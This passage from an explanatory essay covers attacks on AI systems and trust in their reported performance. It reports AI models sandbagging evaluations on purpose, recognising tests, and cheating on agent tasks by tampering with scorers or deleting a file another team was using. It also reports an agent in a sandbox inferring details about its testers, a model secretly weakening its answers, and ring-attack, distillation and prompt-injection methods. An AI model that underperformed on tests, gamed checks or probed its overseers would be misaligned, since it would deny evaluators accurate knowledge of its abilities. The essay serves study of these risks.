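| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The nine-round version beat nearly every earlier adversary almost all the time. The 81% came from a new adversary, which used another form of the ring attack and needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defence. People find the differences between these forms subtle, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them from one explanation, but KataGo seems to have learned each form separately.

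Tseng and colleagues also built a strong Go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost to ring attacks too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never explore the positions in which it is weak. The repairs helped somewhat, since attacks on the repaired versions needed more computing power per win and worked less well when KataGo searched deeply.

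The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Extra training cut one attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weakness. *GPT-Red* (2026) builds this cycle into language model training. One model practises inserting messages that mislead other models, those models learn to resist, and the attacker tries something different. This should remove many weaknesses, but the Go results suggest that some may remain even after the attacker stops finding them.

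### Would secrecy have helped?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A minimax strategy in two-player poker meets this standard, with the player's hidden cards as the key. The Go program KataGo doesn't meet it, so its developers might have been safer keeping it private.

How much safer this is depends on how well an attack carries over from one system to another. Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on two other superhuman programs it had never played, and it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team,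 and even won after giving it nine free stones. Other people have since beaten several more programs this way.

Secrecy therefore seems to offer some protection against an automated attack tuned to one system, but much less against an attack based on an idea that people can understand. An attacker can discover the idea by testing an open program, then use it against a closed one. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) also found that attacks on small poker programs transferred between agents, but those attackers could take away their victims' legal moves, which a real opponent can't do.

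Some weaknesses are specific to one model. The attacker in *GPT-Red* tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks until its developers trained it against many different models, which rewarded it for finding each one's weaknesses. Restricting access to a model might protect it for longer against that kind of search, but it would also keep out people who want to help. KataGo's developers learned about the ring attack from outsiders, who gave them records of the games to train on.

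### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can copy a stronger AI model without finding a weakness in it, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in training. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling somebody else's model without permission is disputed.

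In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

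Here the copier splits its identity across many accounts. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look odd for a single business customer. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, much as a professional bettor mixes ordinary bets with good ones. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by linking accounts through shared payment methods, matching timing, and technical data, some of which pointed to senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't verify most of this.

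Claude's good reputation probably helped the copiers choose their target. According to Anthropic, they concentrated on what Claude did better than other models, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hiding Claude's test scores would have done little to prevent the copying, because copiers can try a model themselves. It would also have deprived customers of information they need to decide what to buy.

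None of the three companies had publicly answered the accusations when TechInformed reported them. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May through July. Either the traffic grew enormously in July, or Anthropic had since linked many more accounts to the company. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports a similar accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot.

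### Governments take sides

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe the copying began in late 2024 or earlier and that its targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service.

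American law gives limited help to AI companies that accuse others of copying their models. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for trade restrictions and then sanctions, because banning accounts does the copiers almost no harm. It also concedes that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

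Critics say AI companies are in a poor position to complain about copying, because they trained their own models on other people's writing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Just Security replies that US courts can already deal with copyright claims, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities away from China's military.

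Not all the evidence of copying comes from the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). But nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying helped, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure what a model learned from them. DeepSeek's share of the February total was about 1%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that the value of copying changes quickly. Claude was an unusually good teacher model for multi-step computer work in early 2026, but that advantage would shrink as other models caught up.

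### Working out a hidden skill

A copier can also try to copy a skill, which is much smaller than a model. A skill here is a package of instructions, reference data and small programs that a general AI agent loads to do a specialised job, such as deciding which security alerts need attention. Some companies sell the agent's work but keep the skill secret. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a customer could reconstruct a skill just by giving the agent ordinary tasks.

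Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, assumed that the customer can watch the agent's steps. They compared the agent's steps when it used the skill with its steps when told not to, and had a language model write a new skill from the differences. Across five kinds of task, the real skills raised success rates by an average of 9.0 percentage points and the reconstructed ones by 6.9, about three-quarters as much.

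Nearly half of that gain didn't require watching the agent, since a skill that a model wrote from the public task description alone raised success by 3.25 points. In a check on one of the models, the reconstructed skills captured only about a fifth of the original rules. So the copies often worked without closely matching the originals, and some of what the companies were protecting was fairly easy to reinvent.

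In *Daydreaming*, Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the customer only the finished work. They reconstructed seven skills, each with about 32 tasks and for roughly $10 to $15. The table shows how much of the real skill's benefit the copies recovered, broken down by the model the attacked agent used.

| Attacked agent's model | Benefit recovered, by checks passed | Benefit recovered, by tasks completed |
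|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | 73% |

The first measure gives credit for partly finished work. Both measures use only five test tasks, so luck affects the results a lot. On one task, two of the copies succeeded every time, while the original succeeded 71% of the time.

Hiding the agent's steps seems to have been the most useful defence. When Tsai and colleagues let the copier see which tools the Claude agent used, the benefit recovered rose from 72% to 87% by checks passed, and from 27% to 80% by tasks completed. In Geng and colleagues' tests, asking directly for the skill recovered nothing once the agent had instructions to refuse. But such instructions can't stop a customer who submits only normal work from copying the skill.

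Tsai and colleagues tried four further defences, such as rewriting customers' requests and removing phrases that matched the hidden skill. None clearly helped, and the copies made under three of them were better than those from the undefended comparison run. We can learn little about the defences from this, because the attack failed even without them. Copies from the comparison run passed 40% of the checks, while an agent with no skill at all had passed 57% in the main experiment.

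### What hiding costs

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful to anyone copying the model, because a new model trained on it can learn the method as well as the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. It also cited safety, because it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble and so didn't want to train the model to make that text presentable.

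Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to developers, but some users found that they could get Claude to print it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response. The system now rejects such edits for accounts opened since August 31, 2026, and for all accounts on the two newest models. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes it harder for someone copying the model to continue under a new name after a ban.

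Anthropic has a business reason to prevent copying, but it also argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with weapons. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that its measures reduced the data copiers obtained by 90% to 99%. These early results come from the company itself and exclude any copying it failed to detect. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is hard to stop.

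These defenses also affect honest users. Developers may have to rewrite software that shortens old conversations or changes an agent's tools halfway through a task. Anthropic says its detectors block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. However, it looks for large numbers of similar questions about a narrow ability, which researchers also send when they test a model. The wrongly blocked requests may therefore come mostly from the people who check these systems.

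Altering answers is worse for researchers than blocking requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first secretly weakened its answers when its system flagged possible distillation. Researchers objected that this could ruin their evaluations, since they might unknowingly publish a score for the weakened version. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised and began telling users when it hands a request to a less capable model. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that these notices also show copiers where the detector intervenes. Massachusetts bookmakers have the same problem when they must tell a customer why they cut his limit.

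Hiding a model's reasoning also takes evidence away from everyone except the developer. A user who can see an agent's steps can stop it when it goes wrong, which is why Geng and colleagues want defences that leave those steps visible. Outside researchers lose a way to check whether a model reached a good answer for a bad reason. The reasoning text is often the best evidence they have, although a model can leave out what influenced its answer.

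Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), is still reliable. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of the text and act on them anyway. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for accidentally training this way more than once. The post also thanks Anthropic for reporting the errors, which outsiders would have had little chance of finding themselves.

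## How far can a model's public reputation be trusted?

Most people choose an AI model by its name and credit that name with whatever the model has done well. But a name such as Gemini 2.5 Flash covers several things that can change separately. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a developer may issue several versions of them under one name. The settings control how the model picks its words, such as how often it chooses an unlikely one. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. An agent also has tools, such as a web browser. The provider is the company that runs the model on its computers, and if the developer has published the weights, many providers may sell the same model.

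Changing any of these can affect how the model behaves. The version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

### One name, several models

Chauvin and colleagues studied how often providers change a model without saying so. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, then picking a token. Some providers reveal the highest of these probabilities. The team sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, every hour for over four months, asking for one token back and recording the probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the team reported a change only when one day's averages differed from the previous day's by far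 more than usual.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and at least one of the changes was probably superficial. But hourly checks on one endpoint would cost only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares the text of the answers. The cheaper method's main limit is that it needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026)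 describes a method that doesn't need them and was tested on 131 endpoints.

A provider can also sell one model under another's name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, and another company's model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this among resellers that offer well-known models in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested three of them on eight models each.

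The team put a fixed set of questions to each of the 24 endpoints and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints looked like a different model from the one advertised. At two of the resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In trials where the team knew which model was running, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. In four of the eleven mismatches, the answers matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, so those four may not have been attempts to cheat customers.

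The worst drop in quality came from three resellers' endpoints where the test's closest match was the right model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered 83.8% of questions in the style of a medical licensing exam correctly when Zhang and colleagues bought it from Google, but about 37% through each reseller. The resellers may have run the right model with bad settings, or the test may have been wrong, and the researchers can't tell which.

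A substitution can also leave a score almost unchanged. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, another small downloadable model. On a test of difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%. That difference could easily be luck, so a customer who checked only the science score would have noticed nothing. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3%.

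Researchers who publish results from these endpoints credit them to the model the reseller advertises. In one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety study that used a reseller would therefore have made Google's model look safer than it was.

Proving that a provider has cheated is harder than noticing a difference in its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own settings and add their own system prompts, usually without documenting them. Its method relies on the fact that an unusual setting shifts all of a provider's answers together. If a provider secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model, those answers should stand out from the rest.

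### Twenty-seven private variants

Developers can also split their own records. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public leaderboard that scores models by users' votes. Users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10. The team saw no private tests by academic groups.

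Choosing the highest of several variants' scores overstates the chosen variant's quality, even if the variants are equally good, because luck probably raised that score the most. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6.3 points on the leaderboard's scale. The table gives the expected gap between the best score and the variants' true level, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

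| Equally good variants tested | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, reached a similar figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text and about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box. LMArena objects that these numbers come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed.

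LMArena's 11-point figure includes only luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between variants. If the variants' true levels had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score out of 27 would be about 42 points above the average variant, and roughly 38 of those points would reflect real differences. Helping developers find their best model is good, as LMArena says, as long as the leaderboard's voters like the same things as the developer's customers. But a rival that enters only one variant can still lose to a developer whose models are worse on average. Nobody outside Meta seems to know how much its 27 variants differed.

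In a small experiment on the site, Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap. But a developer who can discard the lower score gains from this kind of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of that difference is probably real.

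Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after they felt that one of their own models was getting too few votes. LMArena says that it published its policy on private testing in March 2024, that any developer may test models privately, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. If so, the testing was less secret than the paper suggests, though a visitor to the leaderboard still couldn't see how many models a developer had tested privately before a score appeared.

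Investment companies have a similar practice called incubation. They start several funds privately, open the successful ones to the public and close the others. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other new funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. The incubated funds attracted more money when they opened, and then their advantage disappeared.

The excess in a leaderboard score should fade in the same way, because new votes dilute the lucky ones. If the first 3,000 votes stay in the average, another 3,000 will halve the excess. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but about 8 of the 13 excess points would still remain then. The mark would apply only if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, so a developer could test exactly ten and get most of the benefit without the mark.

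New votes also can't correct a score that belongs to a different model. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the version of Llama 4 that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public, so anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of that score got a different model.

### Models with code names

Developers often let the public try a model under a code name before they announce it. In April 2025, OpenAI offered early versions of GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. That August, visitors to LMArena used an image model called nano-banana before Google revealed it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Security contests also hide models' names. In November 2026, the testing company Gray Swan invited people to attack 26 models without telling them which was which, then published the results by name.

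Testing models anonymously before release keeps voters from favoring a brand and gives developers early feedback. LMArena's users also enjoy trying new models early, according to Willison. Singh and colleagues accept that developers need some anonymity before a release, and propose a limit of three private variants at a time instead of a ban. With three equally good variants, the best score would be about 5 points too high after 3,000 votes.

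A code name is a form of fragmentation because it keeps a model's early results separate from the rest of its developer's record. Once the developer has seen those results, it can mention the model's popularity under the code name in the announcement, or drop the name if the model did badly. Few people will ever connect a dropped name with the company.

A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best result wants its record to look strong, whereas a bettor who borrows a friend's account is hiding skill by keeping his good results out of his record. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the unpublished variants' scores, but there is little reason to suspect that they were better than the published ones. A code name may briefly hide a strong model from competitors, which would count as hiding skill, but the developer usually ends that secrecy as soon as it has something to sell.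 Nothing in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that a developer tested a strong variant and kept quiet about it while publishing a weaker one's score, which would be evidence of hiding skill on a leaderboard.

### Recognising a model by its answers

A code name doesn't always keep a model's maker secret. Singh and colleagues identified the makers of 64 private models by asking each one "Who are you?", though 14 models with code names remained unidentified. The answers aren't fully reliable, because a model trained on a rival's outputs may give the rival's name.

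*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how a more careful attacker can train a classifier to recognise a model's writing. The attacker sends the same question to every model on the list, collects many answers from each, and trains the classifier to tell the target's answers from the others. The attacker then asks that question on the leaderboard and uses the classifier to check which of the two answers came from the target. This method identified the right model more than 95% of the time.

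The attacker doesn't need to choose the question. *InterPol* (2026) trains a language model to recognise the target's answers to questions it hasn't seen. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) does the same for pictures, using a fairly simple measure of how similar they are. Slightly altering the pictures makes them harder to recognise but also lowers their quality.

Someone who can recognise a model can vote for it whenever it appears. If a model has won half of 3,000 honest votes and an attacker adds 100 votes for it, its score rises by about 11 points, as much as LMArena expects a developer to gain from testing 50 variants. But the attacker has to wait for the model to appear. Singh and colleagues found that each developer's most frequently shown model appeared in 3.3% to 34% of a day's contests, depending on the developer. Casting 100 votes would take about 3,000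 contests at the lowest rate and about 300 at the highest.

The attacker also needs samples of the target model's writing. Before a model is released, outsiders have none, but its developer has as many as it wants. Anonymity therefore works well against ordinary voters and rivals at that stage, but badly against the developer, which has the most to gain from cheating. None of these papers shows that a developer has cheated this way.

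Recognising a model by its writing can also protect customers. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to catch resellers selling the wrong model. Making a model's writing harder to recognise would help keep voting honest, but it would also make these substitutions harder to detect.

### How much the maker's name tells you

A customer might judge a new model by the company that made it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives some idea of how well this works. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or doing something they plainly shouldn't to reach their goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

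Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios several times each. These are some of the results:

| Maker | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

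Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so customers who relied only on Google's name could have badly misjudged how often a given model cheated. The gap may exist because Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, because 3.8 is an older generation, or both.

The maker's name is some evidence of how a model will behave, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Claude Opus 5 cheated more than the best Gemini 4 model. Small gaps in the table may also be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

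A good reputation for one kind of conduct may not carry over to another. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and says it publishes every result. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

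### What a useful record would contain

A leaderboard usually gives a name and a score. A buyer would learn much more from an entry like this: "Version of March 3, run by its developer with the standard system prompt, default settings and no tools. 3,000 votes. Best of 27 variants, with the other 26 scores below." The buyer could use the version and setup details to check that it is getting the same model. Readers could use the number of variants to correct for luck, and the other scores to see how much the variants really differed.

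Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including the scores of private variants. LMArena's policy is to publish results only for models that the public can use. A compromise would be to publish the scores of failed variants without describing how they worked. Competitors would learn little about how to build a better model, and customers would know how many attempts had gone into the model they were buying.

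Even a complete record can't guarantee that a provider is serving the model the record describes. A buyer can check by running some of the original test questions on the endpoint it plans to use. On the medical exam, 20 questions would probably have been enough to expose the problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the official version would get about 17 right and the resellers' versions about 7. The sample should include some hard questions, since easy ones may not distinguish a good model from a cheap substitute.

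## Do AI models hold back when a good result would count against them?

A buyer who tests a model on a few hard questions assumes that it will do its best, but people don't always do their best when tested. Soviet factory managers were notorious for producing only slightly more than the plan required, because planners based next year's plan on this year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

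### A target that only goes up

Suppose a furniture factory pays a worker a fixed wage for making 100 chairs a month, plus $20 for each extra chair. She can make 130, and she would want at least $5 for the effort of making each extra one. She will work there for two months. The factory doesn't know how fast she is, so it sets the second month's target at the number of chairs she makes in the first.

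If she makes 130 chairs in the first month, she earns $600 in bonuses for $150 worth of effort, a gain of $450. But in the second month she has to make 130 chairs just to earn her wage, and the extra effort costs her $150. Over the two months she gains $300. If she makes only 100 chairs in the first month, the target stays at 100 and she can gain the full $450 in the second. So she holds back at first and works flat out at the end, when she has no later target to protect. (Huddart and colleagues' insider stops adding noise in the last round for the same reason.)

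The factory pays $600 in bonuses either way but gets 30 fewer chairs when she holds back. It could promise not to change the target, but she would have to trust it to keep that promise after seeing her make 130.

A second employer can change her decision. Suppose another factory can see her first month's output and offers her the same wage and bonus with a target of 120. If she makes 130 chairs in both months, she now gains $500, which is better than holding back. Any target up to 122 would persuade her not to hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested the effect of competition in an experiment. Workers held back substantially without competition, but introducing it almost eliminated this behaviour, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

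### Which measurements an agent wants taken

The factory worker decides how much to show on a measure her employer already uses, but an agent may also know of a measure the employer has never thought of. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) works out when the agent would want to mention it.

In their model, a customer wants a plumber to do repairs that are each worth $120 to her. A repair costs the plumber between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and only he knows the cost. The customer names a price, and the plumber accepts if it covers his cost. A customer who knows nothing else does best by offering $60.

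Before the customer sets any prices, the plumber can mention something, such as the age of the pipes, that shows which repairs are unusually hard or easy. The customer can then check it for every job, so the plumber can't lie about it or leave out the cases that don't suit him. The table gives average profits per job for these numbers.

| What the customer learns | Prices offered | Plumber's profit | Customer's profit |
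|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 for every job | $18.00 | $36.00 |
| Which jobs cost over $80 | $100 for those, $60 for the rest | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| The same, but half the labels are random | $93.33 for jobs labelled hard, $60 for the rest | $21.00 | $36.67 |
| Which jobs cost under $20 | $20 for those, $70 for the rest | $14.50 | $45.00 |

The plumber wants the customer to know which jobs are hard, because he then gets $100 for jobs he would have turned down at $60, and the price of the other jobs stays the same. But he doesn't want the customer to know which jobs are easy. He was getting $60 for work that cost him $10 on average, and the higher price for the other jobs doesn't make up for the profit he loses on the easy ones.

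He does best by adding noise to the measure. When half the labels are random, 40% of the jobs labelled hard are ordinary ones, and he gets $93.33 for those too. The customer also does slightly better than with no information. Wang and colleagues found other cases in which an agent prefers revealing nothing to revealing everything, but likes revealing a noisy measure best, and both sides gain from the noise. Huddart and colleagues' insider also adds noise, but the people watching her would always prefer that she didn't.

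These results depend on how much the customer values the work. If each repair were worth $200 or more, the customer would offer $100 for every job anyway, and any information could only lower the plumber's income.

A measure that identifies the easy jobs is a measure of skill, so the result agrees with the ratchet effect. But Wang and colleagues' agent decides only once, before any results come in, whether the other side will have the measure. That describes an AI company better than a model taking a test. A company might tell a regulator about a measure that shows how expensive a safeguard is, but not about one that shows how cheaply the company could do more.

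### What a strong result can lead to

AI companies now restrict models because of good results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating, the company's first for any model. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first only to businesses, so that they could fix their own weaknesses.

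Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. A model would have to hide its skill to avoid the first kind of consequence, but it would have to hide only its bad conduct to avoid the second.

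In the 2011 experiment, competition nearly stopped workers from holding back because a proven worker could get better terms. A model can't take its test scores to another developer, but its developer has customers to win. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. The model's critical rating delayed sales but also advertised how capable it was. So the ratchet effect may be weaker for companies than for models, if models care about the consequences at all.

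Hidden skill would do the most damage where a company argues that its model is safe because it can't do anything very dangerous. These "inability" arguments depend on tests that measure the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models, published a template for such arguments in 2024.

To hide skill for this reason, a model would need to do four things:

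1. recognise that it is taking a test;
2. foresee that a high score will lead to something such as retraining or restriction;
3. prefer to avoid that outcome;
4. do worse on the questions that matter, without doing so badly or so oddly that the evaluators notice.

### Recognising a test

The first condition has the most evidence. In April 2026 AISI published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. When asked, all the models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. Neither of the two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, sabotaged anything of its own accord, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew it was a test.

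Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for both a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and its tendency to say so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish tests from real use when asked, but the Opus preview brought up the subject less often unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may therefore underestimate how often it could tell.

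The count can also be too high, because some models write that they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work. If a model writes this everywhere, writing it during a test doesn't show that it recognised the test.

An agent with tools can also look for evidence. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent named the organisation, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

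### Underperforming to avoid a consequence

Researchers had some evidence for the other three conditions by the end of 2024, though they had set up the situations themselves. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models multiplication problems and background documents. In one version, according to the documents, a model scoring above 50% would be trained to remove its arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right with documents that favoured a high score and 34% with documents that warned against one. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also did worse after the warning.

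In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing normally on harmless ones, and the models could do so. They also got models to aim for particular scores. Since the models were following instructions, this is evidence that they can hold back, but not that they are inclined to.

These models are long out of date, but later ones have shown the same behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research described a test in which OpenAI's o3 read that a high score in chemistry could prevent its release, and decided to get some of the questions wrong.

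In these experiments, researchers told the model what a high score would lead to, which real evaluators don't usually do. A current model might work this out anyway, since OpenAI and other companies publish their rules for restricting models based on test results, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

The third condition is also stranger for a model than for a factory worker, who will still be there in the second month to face the higher target. A model's run usually ends with the test, and any restriction falls on later runs or a later version. The model would have a reason to hold back only if it cared what happened to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 acted as if they cared, but they may also have treated the documents as hints about what someone wanted them to do.

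Clumsy sandbagging is fairly easy to detect. A model that knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and will get 12 or fewer right only about once in a thousand attempts. A score of 12 would be good evidence that the model knew the answers and avoided them. But a model that can control its score can avoid such a suspiciously low result by aiming for 25, or for 60 when it could have got 90.

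In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways of catching more careful sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This is much less of a problem for an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

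### The replays of the Mythos 5 incident

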